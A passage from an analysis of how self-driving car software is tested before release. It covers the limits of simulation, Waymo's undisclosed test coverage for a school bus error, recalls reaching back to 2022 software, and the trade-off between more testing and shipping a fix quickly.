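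Simulated traffic may also be unrealistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can match reality for one version of the software but not for the next, because the new version may confuse human drivers in ways the simulator does not include. Cruise's simulations rarely reproduced the bus crash, which supports the wider concern about simulation.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced the publication of the company's criteria for deciding when its system is ready for the road. But Waymo did not say in its school bus report to NHTSA which tests the August release had passed, or whether they included a stopped school bus, so it is unclear whether the tests missed the error or did not cover it.

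Comparing releases would also miss errors that were there from the start. The recalls over the towed pickup, the pole and the construction zones all cover software going back to March 17, 2022. If every version made the same mistake, a comparison would show no change. Developers would have to think of the situation first and test for it directly.

More testing delays a release, which can make driving less safe when the release contains a repair. Waymo began installing its school bus hotfix six days after deciding to release it. Several more weeks of testing might have exposed gaps in the hotfix, but Waymo's cars would have kept using the old software around school buses in the meantime, unless the company had also restricted driving during school hours.
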